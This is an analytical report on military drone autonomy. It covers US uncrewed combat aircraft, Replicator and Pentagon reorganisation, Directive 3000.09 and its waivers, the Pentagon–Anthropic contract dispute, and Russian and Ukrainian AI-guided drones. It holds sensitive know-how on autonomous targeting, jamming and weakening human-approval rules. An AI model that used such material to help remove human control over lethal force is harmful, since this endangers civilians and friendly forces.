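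If the operator picks a particular enemy aircraft, the CCA is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. But those "parameters" could become much looser. A pilot who authorised attacks on any fighter inside a certain area for the next ten minutes would leave the choice of target to the machine. The Air Force could make that change through software and orders, without altering the aircraft.

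The Air Force did not explain in its announcement what a CCA does when it loses its link to the operator. Under the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft were only allowed to attack targets an operator had already selected if communications failed. A CCA that followed this rule could fly home, keep watching with its sensors or perhaps finish an attack already ordered, but it could not start a new one.

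Uncrewed combat aircraft depend on communication links because the Air Force requires a person to order each shot. This would be a serious weakness over the Taiwan Strait, where China would try to jam the links. Without them, the aircraft could not receive orders to fire or report what they detected. If the Air Force ever drops the requirement, unreliable links seem a more likely reason than pilots' slow reactions.

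### Chinese and Russian aircraft

China has shown a wide range of uncrewed combat aircraft. The stealthy GJ-11 attack drone appeared in a Beijing parade in 2019, and in November 2025 the Chinese air force released video of one flying with a crewed J-20 fighter. The parade of September 2025 included several newer designs that resemble the American CCAs or look like full-sized fighters without cockpits. Aircraft shown in a parade may be only models. The GJ-11 video is better evidence because it shows the drone in flight, but it does not establish who controlled the drone or what it could do without help.

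Less is publicly known about Chinese work on AI pilots than about DARPA's. State media reported in 2021 that AI had beaten military pilots in simulators, and in 2023 Chinese researchers described a real dogfight between small drones in which AI beat a person flying by remote control. By the end of 2025, China had not publicly reported any test in which an uncrewed jet shot down another aircraft. It may have carried one out in secret, so this comparison covers only what each country has published.

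Russia's S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealthy drone, first flew in 2019 and soon afterwards flew alongside a crewed Su-57 fighter. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down an S-70 over eastern Ukraine, apparently because its operators had lost control of it. Ukrainian forces found the remains of a glide bomb in the wreckage, so Russia had probably been using or testing the drone as a bomber in the war. The wreckage is stronger evidence of operational use than anything China has published, but the incident also suggests that a drone may have to be destroyed if its operators lose their link to it. Russia has made few S-70s, and there is no public evidence that one can fight other aircraft by itself.

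### Cost, numbers and pilots

Kendall has argued that the United States must automate because threats are becoming too fast and complex for people. That may turn out to be true of dogfights and incoming missiles, but it does not explain the present CCA programme well, because a person must still order the drone to fire, and can't make that decision any sooner than the pilot of a crewed fighter. The decision may even take longer, since the operator has to understand what a distant aircraft has detected and then send the order over a radio link.

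Cost explains more of the Air Force's interest in these drones than speed does. The Air Force originally aimed to pay between a quarter and a third of the price of an F-35 for each drone, so the money for 50 F-35s would buy 150 to 200 drones. More aircraft mean more missiles in the air and more targets for the enemy. A commander can also send a drone ahead to search with an infrared sensor while the crewed jets stay back, which improves detection, the main advantage in a long-range fight. If the enemy shoots the drone down, the Air Force doesn't lose a pilot who took years to train.

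Supporters of the speed argument can reply that flying a drone involves many small decisions, and that no pilot could make them for several drones while also flying a fighter. This is a good reason for automation, but it mainly concerns tempo. The software lets one person direct more aircraft, and that person still decides when to shoot.

The largest danger in the CSIS Taiwan games was Chinese missiles hitting aircraft on the ground. Having more aircraft would not remove that danger, because both American CCA models need runways. CCAs would reduce China's first-strike advantage only if small crews could move them between many airfields, and the Air Force has begun practising such deployments.

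### Would cheap aircraft make clashes likelier?

Governments may send an uncrewed aircraft closer to an opponent's forces than they would send a pilot, and the opponent may be more willing to shoot it down. Both would make clashes more likely, but past cases suggest that countries tolerate the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a crewed aircraft. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the likely deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the United States protested but did not retaliate with force. By contrast, a collision between a Chinese fighter and a crewed American spy plane in 2001 killed the Chinese pilot and led to an 11-day crisis over the 24 Americans China detained.

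Replacing crewed patrols with drones could still raise the overall risk of retaliation if it leads to many more clashes, even though each one is less dangerous. If the number of clashes triples and each is half as likely to provoke retaliation, the risk rises by 50 percent. If each is only a fifth as likely to provoke it, the risk falls by 40 percent. There have been too few cases to tell which is closer to the truth.

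The drones in the 2019 and 2023 incidents also did not fire at anyone. A CCA carries missiles, and if it shot down a Chinese fighter, the pilot's death would matter as much to Beijing as one caused by an F-22. Chinese commanders who saw a group of armed drones approaching might also think an attack was starting, and the absence of pilots would give them no reason to wait.

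## American drone programmes for a war over Taiwan

The Air Force's uncrewed fighters cost tens of millions of dollars each, and even 500 would be a small force beside the fleet China could send across the Taiwan Strait. Since 2023 the Pentagon has also tried to buy much cheaper drones by the thousand. Its leaders constantly cite speed to justify this, but they mostly mean how fast they can buy and improve the drones.

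### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023. It was to deliver several thousand "attritable" (cheap enough to lose) autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Hicks presented them as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The term "autonomous" was used loosely and included drones that navigate by themselves but leave the choice of target to an operator.

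Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, gave the best-known account of how such drones might defend Taiwan. In 2024 he told The Washington Post of a plan to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" once an invasion fleet set out. Drones in the air, on the water and underwater would harass the fleet for about a month while other American forces got ready and arrived. The plan is meant to address the kind of delay in the American response that let China land far more troops in the CSIS Taiwan war games.

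Seconds matter little in attacks on ships crossing the Taiwan Strait. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a transport ship sailing at 15 knots needs almost five hours to cross. An operator could spend several minutes checking a target while the ship was still crossing.

Replicator fell far short of its goal, delivering only hundreds of drones by its deadline of August 2025, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by a former Army aviation officer. Most were Switchblades, small drones that circle until an operator picks a target and then dive onto it. They cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. The larger Switchblade carries an anti-tank warhead and flies about 40 kilometres, so it does more than the cheapest Ukrainian models. But it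 can't cross the strait, so somebody on Taiwan or a nearby boat would have to launch it.

The Pentagon found about $500 million for Replicator in 2024 and requested about the same for 2025. A billion dollars would in principle buy 10,000 Switchblades, so the high price does not explain the shortfall by itself. Two officials who worked on the programme told Steckler that procedure was a main cause. Hicks had used the armed services' existing budgets to avoid creating "new bureaucracy", but the services then insisted on their usual contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and one office managed the Switchblade drone while another managed its munition. The officials' account is plausible, although people who worked on a disappointing programme have some reason to blame procedure. The Pentagon has since merged many such offices.

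### The successors

In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. It also began Drone Dominance, a competition for more than $1 billion in contracts to supply small attack drones. The Shrike 10 Fiber, from the Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner Skycutter, won the first phase with 99.3 points out of 100, over ten points ahead of the next entry. Its pilot steers it through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it, so it resists jamming without needing autonomy. But the cable limits its range, so it would be better suited to defending a Taiwanese beach than to attacks in the middle of the strait.

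LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone, can fly several hundred kilometres. Its maker, SpektreWorks, which may have as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and LUCAS was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. The Pentagon can evidently move fast when it copies a simple design that already works. But Steckler thinks it is unclear how far SpektreWorks can expand production. A basic Shahed-type drone also flies to fixed coordinates, so to hit a moving ship it would need updates on the ship's position, or a sensor and software to find the ship on its own.

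Hegseth has also repeatedly reorganised the offices in charge. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes a memo that created a single manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. According to *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026), the Autonomous Warfare Command followed on September 30, and by October 2 the Army was setting up its own autonomy command.

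The four-star command is to have "service-like authorities", as Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports. That suggests powers over buying and developing forces that normally belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force. A team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West, a former energy trader and Marine, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, has a year to set it up. On November 30 West and Strasiser issued a memo that calls for "initial operational capability", the point at which the command can begin its work, by October 1, 2027. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) lists the steps before then:

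| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on robotics careers |
| December 31, 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's powers |
| January 7, 2027 | Nominate a commander |
| October 1, 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

These milestones are for a headquarters, and the command could meet them all without adding any drones to the defence of Taiwan. It also needs a law to become a full combatant command. If Congress doesn't pass one, the memo calls for Hegseth to delegate existing powers instead, so the command might open on time but with less authority than planned.

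The money is uncertain too. It is supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) describes that bill's passage as in doubt. Press accounts of the 2027 budget request put the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's share at about $54 billion, up from about $226 million a year earlier, with most of it also depending on reconciliation. The size of the request shows how much the Pentagon wants these weapons, but Congress has not yet approved it.

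### What "speed wins" means

Hegseth wrote in the Department of War's January 9 AI strategy that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment is how well an AI system does what its makers and users intend. Out of context, these lines could be misread as a plan to let machines fire sooner.

Most of the orders that follow concern adaptation speed. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Developers are to get feedback from users within days and release updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". One of seven leading projects, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, likewise promised to match the velocity of the American AI industry, according to GovCIO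 Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Decision speed is mainly addressed by another project, Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

The new command's founders put even less weight on decision speed. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". The mission statement in the November memo includes adaptation, scalable and cost-effective drones, and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on stopping a drone than the drone cost. Project Agincourt's planned measure of success is how quickly a problem at the front gets a working solution, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Annett, by contrast, expects differences in decision-making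 ability and speed to be decisive.

No public budget divides spending by kind of speed, but the drone contracts support the same conclusion as the mission statement. Replicator, Drone Dominance and LUCAS all buy large numbers of fairly cheap weapons, most of which still need an operator. Decision software also gets substantial funding. Palantir's contract for Maven has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion, though Maven's main benefit so far has been tempo. On this evidence, numbers, cost and adaptation speed drive drone spending much more than decision speed does.

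Adapting drones quickly might matter less in a war over Taiwan than in Ukraine, where both sides have had years to change theirs. Most of the CSIS war games covered about three weeks, which is enough time for a few software updates but hardly enough to design a new drone, build a factory and ship the drones across the Pacific. In the opening weeks, Taiwan's defenders would fight with the drones already on the island. Adaptation would matter more before the war, as China developed new jammers and decoys, or if the first battle ended in stalemate.

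Hegseth gives no estimates to support ranking delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. That ranking is reasonable enough for a program that summarises reports, where a person can correct a mistake the same day, but it is harder to defend for weapons, as USS Gettysburg's faulty identification system showed. A model that changes every month also needs testing every month, but Steckler reports that in May 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent and budget by 80 percent.

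### Large numbers and broken links

Large numbers of drones make automation attractive even when speed doesn't matter. By CSIS's figure of three to six people for each small-drone strike, 2,000 drones attacking at once would need 6,000 to 12,000 people. If software did the flying and one person supervised 20 drones, 100 people would be enough. If all 2,000 drones found a target within the same hour, each supervisor would have 20 attacks to approve, or three minutes for each. Large numbers are therefore a strong reason to automate flying and navigation, but they don't by themselves require a machine to choose the target.

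Jamming is a stronger reason. Hughes's salvo model shows what happens if jamming keeps drones away from the fleet. Suppose a commander has $30 million, enough for ten anti-ship missiles at $3 million each or 300 drones at $100,000 each. The enemy has ten ships that can each stop three incoming weapons, so they would stop all ten missiles. A drone's warhead is small, so assume that disabling a ship takes 20 drone hits.

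| Share of drones that reach the fleet | Drones arriving | Drones that get past the defences | Ships disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 270 | 10 |
| 50% | 150 | 120 | 6 |
| 25% | 75 | 45 | 2 |
| 10% | 30 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, and they are too favourable to the drones, because ships could shoot down many slow drones with guns. Even so, the drones lose their whole cost advantage if only one in ten arrives. If jamming causes most of the losses, better onboard navigation could matter more than a lower price.

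A commander can decide in advance what a drone should do if its link fails. It could turn back, or finish an attack on a ship that an operator had already picked. It could also search an area and attack any ship of a certain type, and only this option would make it an autonomous weapon.

If the link lasts until the operator has seen the ship, the drone only needs to be able to finish the attack by itself. Suppose its camera can identify a ship from 10 kilometres away. If the fleet's jammers break the link at 5 kilometres, the operator has time to choose a target. If they break it at 30 kilometres, the operator never sees the ship, and the drone must choose a target itself or abandon the attack. Combat in Ukraine has already pushed both sides towards drones that can keep operating without a link.

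Drones would find it hard to choose targets well in the Taiwan Strait. It is a busy shipping route, and China would probably use civilian ferries to carry troops, so a ship's type would not reliably show whether it was a lawful target. A commander could make the task easier by warning shipping away and letting the drones attack only inside the invasion lanes and only for a few hours. But small drones have little power to spare for computing. The best object-recognition software that fits on them performs roughly 30 percent worse than its laboratory versions, according to Steckler.

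### Directive 3000.09

American policy does not forbid such a weapon, but it sets conditions. When the Pentagon last revised Directive 3000.09, in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". An autonomous weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", work as expected in realistic tests, and stay within the time and area its commander has set. If it can't stay within those limits, it must stop or ask an operator. The people who order or operate it must follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

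Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before development begins and before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree to development, and the under secretary for acquisition must agree before the weapon enters service. A new working group advises them.

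Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or occupied bases, such as Phalanx;
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels by attacking equipment, not people;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical means such as jamming against equipment.

A Switchblade whose operator chooses its target therefore needs no special review, but a drone that searched the strait and chose which ship to attack would need one unless the deputy secretary waived it for urgent military need. The directive would be a weak barrier in a war because the deputy secretary could waive the review quickly.

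The public cannot tell how much the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons has slowed anything down. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. As a result, there is no good evidence that the review has held back useful drones or stopped dangerous ones.

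In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the policy annually. No new version seems to have been published by early December, three months after the September 3 deadline, although the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) warned that the update could mean a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The new text could be looser or stricter, because Trump's instructions call for removing "unnecessary barriers" to rapid use but also for AI that is reliable and controllable.

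The January strategy gave Hegseth another way around the rules by creating a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. The board could presumably waive the directive, which is Pentagon policy, but not the law that requires realistic field testing. No such waiver is publicly known, though given the secrecy about reviews, this is only weak evidence that none exists.

Some members of Congress want firmer limits. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). If it became law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. Senator Gallego's office published questions to Hegseth about friendly fire, and about whether an adversary might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous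 weapon to turn allies against hosting American forces. The second question matters a great deal for Taiwan because American aircraft could hardly fight there without bases in Japan.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy also gave Pentagon buyers 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already in use on the Pentagon's classified networks, refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

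Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without a person involved, and that using them that way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He accepted partly autonomous weapons, thought fully autonomous ones might eventually be needed for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them reliable. Pentagon officials replied that they did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. Michael also brought up missile defence, where a person might have too little time to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile.

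At the end of February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's steps against the company "unprecedented coercive actions". Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington left a separate designation in force while it considered the case. In June Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy. National security agencies must now ensure that no company can switch off or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

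Missile defence is the Pentagon's only argument here about decision speed, and it is a weak reason to change Claude's terms. Aegis and Phalanx have fired at missiles for decades without needing a person's approval or a language model. A large language model also takes time to respond and usually runs in a distant data centre. It is better suited to planning an attack or dividing targets among a swarm.

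The argument about dependence is much stronger. If a headquarters has built its plans around a model, losing it during a war could be disastrous, whatever the supplier's reasons. Anthropic's best answer is that "any lawful use" gives little protection, because no American law bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. The company's reliability argument will also weaken if the models perform reliably in realistic tests.

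The two sides may have meant different things by "autonomous". In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the military's push for AI weapons has exposed how little people agree on what an autonomous weapon is. If an officer approves an attack on a fleet and a model then assigns each drone a ship, some people would call the result fully autonomous and others would not.

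There is no public sign that the dispute delayed the drones for Taiwan. According to Steckler, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed Pentagon contracts without Anthropic's limits, and both faced criticism and resignations over the contracts.

### Why urgency has not produced the drones

Steckler sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units and human oversight. Hegseth's reforms deal mainly with bureaucracy. The Pentagon has abolished its slow formal process for setting requirements and put one official in charge of each group of weapons. These changes should prevent another split like the one over the Switchblade, but they won't increase the supply of motors or trained crews.

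Manufacturing may be the hardest problem in a war with China. Chinese drones make up 90 percent of the American commercial market, and American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. Restrictions keep many Chinese parts out of American weapons, which one manufacturer said made building drones "literally 100 times more expensive". That seems exaggerated as a general figure, but wages explain part of the difference. A worker at one Ukrainian electronics company earns about $500 a month, roughly a tenth of the American wage. Money alone cannot fix these problems quickly, because some parts have only two or three suppliers in the world.

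Soldiers don't always use the drones that the military buys. The Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone, and one squadron won an Army award partly for its commitment to the idea. But the Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the Apache could handle, and some units eventually left it behind when they went to war. In 2024, during the fighting with the Houthis, a warship's captain put off installing an AI software update, unsure about relying on it in combat. Replicator made the problem worse by sending units new drones without new instructions on how to fight with them.

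Testing takes time for good reasons. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 and flew it a year later, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. Ukraine has cut the approval time for some drones to two weeks. One Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a drone goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That works for a cheap drone with a pilot, but an autonomous boat could attack friendly ships before anyone discovered the fault. Hasty testing is therefore most dangerous for the weapons that Hegseth most wants to speed up.

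Politics also delays drone programmes. Congress often funds the Pentagon through short-term bills, which makes it risky for a company to build a factory, and members protect older weapons made in their districts. Human oversight slows individual attacks, but the length of the delay depends largely on the rules. Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The waits were shorter in Iraq because the rules were looser and ground commanders gave clearance more readily. A force can therefore make decisions much faster by loosening its rules, without handing the decisions to a machine.

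Steckler largely accepts that a real war would remove most of these obstacles, but expects the shortage of parts and the difficulty of integrating new weapons to persist throughout it. A war over Taiwan might be decided before either problem eased.

### Deterrence or provocation

Drones could deter an invasion because China would have to move large, slow ships through a known stretch of water, and keep doing so to supply the troops it lands. In the CSIS war games, the United States ran out of its best anti-ship missiles within a week. Thousands of cheap drones could keep up the attack after that. They need no runways, and troops can spread them among garages, tunnels and fishing harbours. A first strike would therefore destroy few of them, which could improve crisis stability.

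The drones can deter China only if they are on Taiwan before a war and China believes they will get through. If most of them are in warehouses in the United States, Beijing might reasonably conclude that they would arrive too late. Demonstrating a drone makes the threat more convincing, but it also helps Chinese engineers design a jammer or a decoy against it.

The opposing case is that the drones feed a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Beijing cannot be sure that a drone with a range of several hundred kilometres is only for sinking an invasion fleet, since it could also hit ports and airfields on the mainland. If the United States rushed thousands of them to Taiwan during a crisis, China would have a reason to blockade the island or attack before they arrived. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and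 AI* warns more generally that adopting autonomous systems too eagerly could lead to unintended escalation, and gives the example of using uncrewed vessels to deceive an opponent.

How provocative American drones are to China depends on which ones the Pentagon buys and when it delivers them. Short-range drones that Taiwan stores in peacetime can do little harm to China unless it invades, and China would gain little by attacking them first. Long-range drones that arrive during a crisis are far more provocative. Neither kind would help much against a blockade by Chinese coast guard ships, because Taiwan or the United States would have to decide whether to fire first.

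## Russia and Ukraine: autonomy as an answer to jamming

The war in Ukraine is the best available evidence of how autonomy spreads between two capable opponents, because each side has spent years jamming the other's drones and copying its ideas. Both have moved towards autonomy mainly because radio links fail, and only occasionally because people decide too slowly. The clearest case of people being too slow is the defence of Ukrainian cities against jet-powered drones.

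### What happens when the link fails

Most small attack drones in the war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video. The radio link is weakest at the end of the flight, because the drone dives low, where hills and buildings block the signal, and the target may carry its own jammer. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the range of these portable jammers at 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes about 11 seconds to cover 300 metres, and without a link the pilot cannot see or steer during that time. Even without jamming, the video can lag by two or three seconds, in which a truck at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres.

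Onboard guidance takes over for those last seconds. The pilot finds the target on the video and marks it while the drone is still outside the jammer's reach. Software on the drone then looks for the same pattern in each new frame and steers towards it without a link. The drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because a person picked the specific target. The software may not identify what kind of object it is following, which can cause odd mistakes. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

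A drone that chooses its own target has a much harder task, because it must search an area, identify the objects in it and decide which to attack, with nobody to correct it. A video of a drone hitting a truck after losing its signal shows which kind of drone it was only if it also shows whether a pilot had marked the truck beforehand.

### How much guidance helps

The most widely used figures come from CSIS, which interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones a unit needs for each hit falls from between six and seven to between one and two.

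These are estimates from people in the war, not trial results, and the actual gain may be smaller. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance, so for them the improvement would be about twofold rather than fivefold. Manufacturers have an interest in quoting good results. A drone that lands within a "reasonable radius" also counts as a success, even if the tank survives.

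Other accounts are mixed. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years told a source cited by the Institute for the Study of War that it was still "raw" and did poorly against moving targets. In November a Ukrainian pilot told Reuters that a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent tank would have been impossible without it (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025)). Guidance very probably helps, and helps novices most, but nobody has published a reliable measure of how much.

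Fibre-optic drones, such as the winner of Drone Dominance's first phase, avoid jamming without AI because they are controlled through a cable. Russia deployed them in large numbers from mid-2024, while machine vision was still unreliable, and Ukraine then raced to catch up. Autonomy software still has the advantage against targets beyond the cable's reach.

### Russian drones that recognise targets

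The Molniya is a foam and plywood attack drone that volunteers first built in garages. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, puts its original price at about $300, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets. The Molniya is the most important Russian example of AI used in large numbers of weapons. A person chooses the target by marking a contrasting, moving shape, and the basic machine vision in every mass-produced Molniya then follows it.

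Bondar concludes that the V2U is probably the first fully autonomous weapon Russia has used in combat. V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, which an operator could have used to control them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other outside link, but had a computer that could run image-recognition software.

Nobody could have steered a drone that had no modem, but somebody could have loaded a target location before launch, so the drone did not necessarily choose its own target. Bondar's other evidence includes an incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. But V2Us recovered after that date still had modems, so an operator may have been involved. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* adds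 that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, a pilot can also fly the V2U by video. The evidence for real autonomy is therefore good for the later version, which has no modem, but weaker for the May 2025 incident, which people cite most often.

How well the V2U chooses targets probably depends on what they are. Calibre Defence thinks software can recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, since little else looks like them. But both armies also drive civilian cars and vans to the front, and a drone could hardly identify one as military unless it saw soldiers get in. According to Bondar, Russia has kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties. *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* reports that Russian military writers still insist on human control in the near term, which is hard to reconcile with a drone that chooses its own targets.

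Russia has also been adding object recognition to the Shahed-type drones it sends against cities. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* says the first confirmed combat use of one with a camera and an AI module was in June 2025, and describes the Geran-4 of 2026 as able to find and strike targets by itself. Another version, the MS001, has a thermal camera and a computer for recognising objects, according to a Ukrainian general cited in Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Both descriptions come from Ukrainian sources, and the list of the MS001's parts is poor evidence of how well it picks targets.

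### Ukraine's answer

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. AI guidance spread quickly afterwards. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates the large-scale use of this guidance to 2025 in short-range FPV drones and to 2026 in "middle strike" drones, which attack supply routes well behind the front.

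The best known of these is the Hornet, which is made by the American company Perennial Autonomy and can fly more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told Janes (2026), a defence publisher, that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September 2026, or about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, puts the price of such drones in the thousands of dollars.

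Accounts differ on how independent the Hornet is. Janes describes a system that can detect, track and attack targets by itself, while RSIS calls this class of drone semi-autonomous. Public sources do not show whether an operator confirms each truck while the link lasts or simply sends the drone to a stretch of road. If operators commonly do the latter, Ukraine is using autonomous weapons in far larger numbers than the 30 to 50 V2Us a day that Russia was reportedly launching in spring 2025.

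### Interceptors, where speed does matter

Russia launches Shahed-type drones by the hundred, and missiles are too expensive to use against all of them. Ukraine therefore builds small interceptor drones that fly at the attacking drones and destroy them. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council counts 100,000 made in a year and claims that more than 60 percent of missions succeed. By February 2026 interceptors accounted for about 30 percent of the Russian drones that Ukraine destroyed, according to an air force commander cited in Romanenko (2026), *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*. But the Kyiv Independent reported that Ukraine's commander-in-chief had already credited them with most Shahed interceptions in October 2025. The two officials may have been counting different things, so the share is uncertain.

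Most of this success does not depend on AI. In August 2026, only some interceptors had software to help the operator lock onto a target and hold it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Штучний інтелект допомагає знищувати "Шахеди"* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* describes a more automated interceptor, which automates 95 percent of the process and shot down a Shahed after a single click. Ukraine's defence ministry calls it autonomous, but the Pentagon would call it semi-autonomous if the click approves one particular target.

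Jet-powered drones have strengthened the case for automation because they can cut the time Ukraine's mobile gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*). Six seconds is presumably the worst case. An ordinary Shahed flies at about 180 kilometres an hour and a jet-powered one at perhaps 500, so speed alone would reduce a minute to about 22 seconds, which is still short for a crew with a machine gun. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reports that Ukraine had more than a dozen AI-driven gun turrets near Kyiv by October 2026.

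Interceptors usually chase a drone and hit it from behind, which doesn't work if the drone is faster. In December Ukraine reported that an AI-guided interceptor had hit a jet-powered Geran-5 head-on (Laichter, 2026, *AI-guided drone takes down Geran-5 head-on, Ukraine says*). If an interceptor flew at 300 kilometres an hour towards a target approaching at 500, they would close at 222 metres a second. A camera that picked out the target a kilometre away would leave 4.5 seconds to correct the course. A pilot whose video lagged by two seconds would lose almost half of that time.

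As with warship defence, the task is narrow and gives neither side a reason to strike first. But Ukraine has its own aircraft and drones in the same sky, so it could still shoot down one of its own by mistake, as USS Gettysburg did.

### From sighting to strike

Russia has greatly shortened its kill chain, mostly without AI. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes the main tool, a pair of linked programs called Glaz ("eye") and Groza ("thunderstorm"). A drone operator puts a crosshair on a target and clicks once. Glaz works out the coordinates from the drone's position data and sends them to a teammate's tablet, where Groza uses stored firing tables to calculate how to aim the gun. An officer passes the result to the crew. When the first shell lands, the drone operator marks the impact, and Groza corrects the aim. The process used to take hours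 and now takes minutes.

| Step | What saves time | Does it need AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A cheap drone is already overhead | No |
| Fix | Software reads the position from the drone's data | No |
| Target | A program looks up the firing table | No |
| Engage with artillery | The crew gets numbers on a screen, not by voice | No |
| Engage with a drone | Machine vision can guide the last stretch | Sometimes |
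| Assess | The same drone watches the impact | No |

Simpler command helped as much as the software did. Russia spent years building an ambitious digital network for its army, but in combat its links were unreliable and vulnerable to jamming. Soldiers instead used a hiking map app and Discord, a chat service for gamers, and volunteers later built replacements. These tools connect the person who sees the target to the person who fires, with few others in between.

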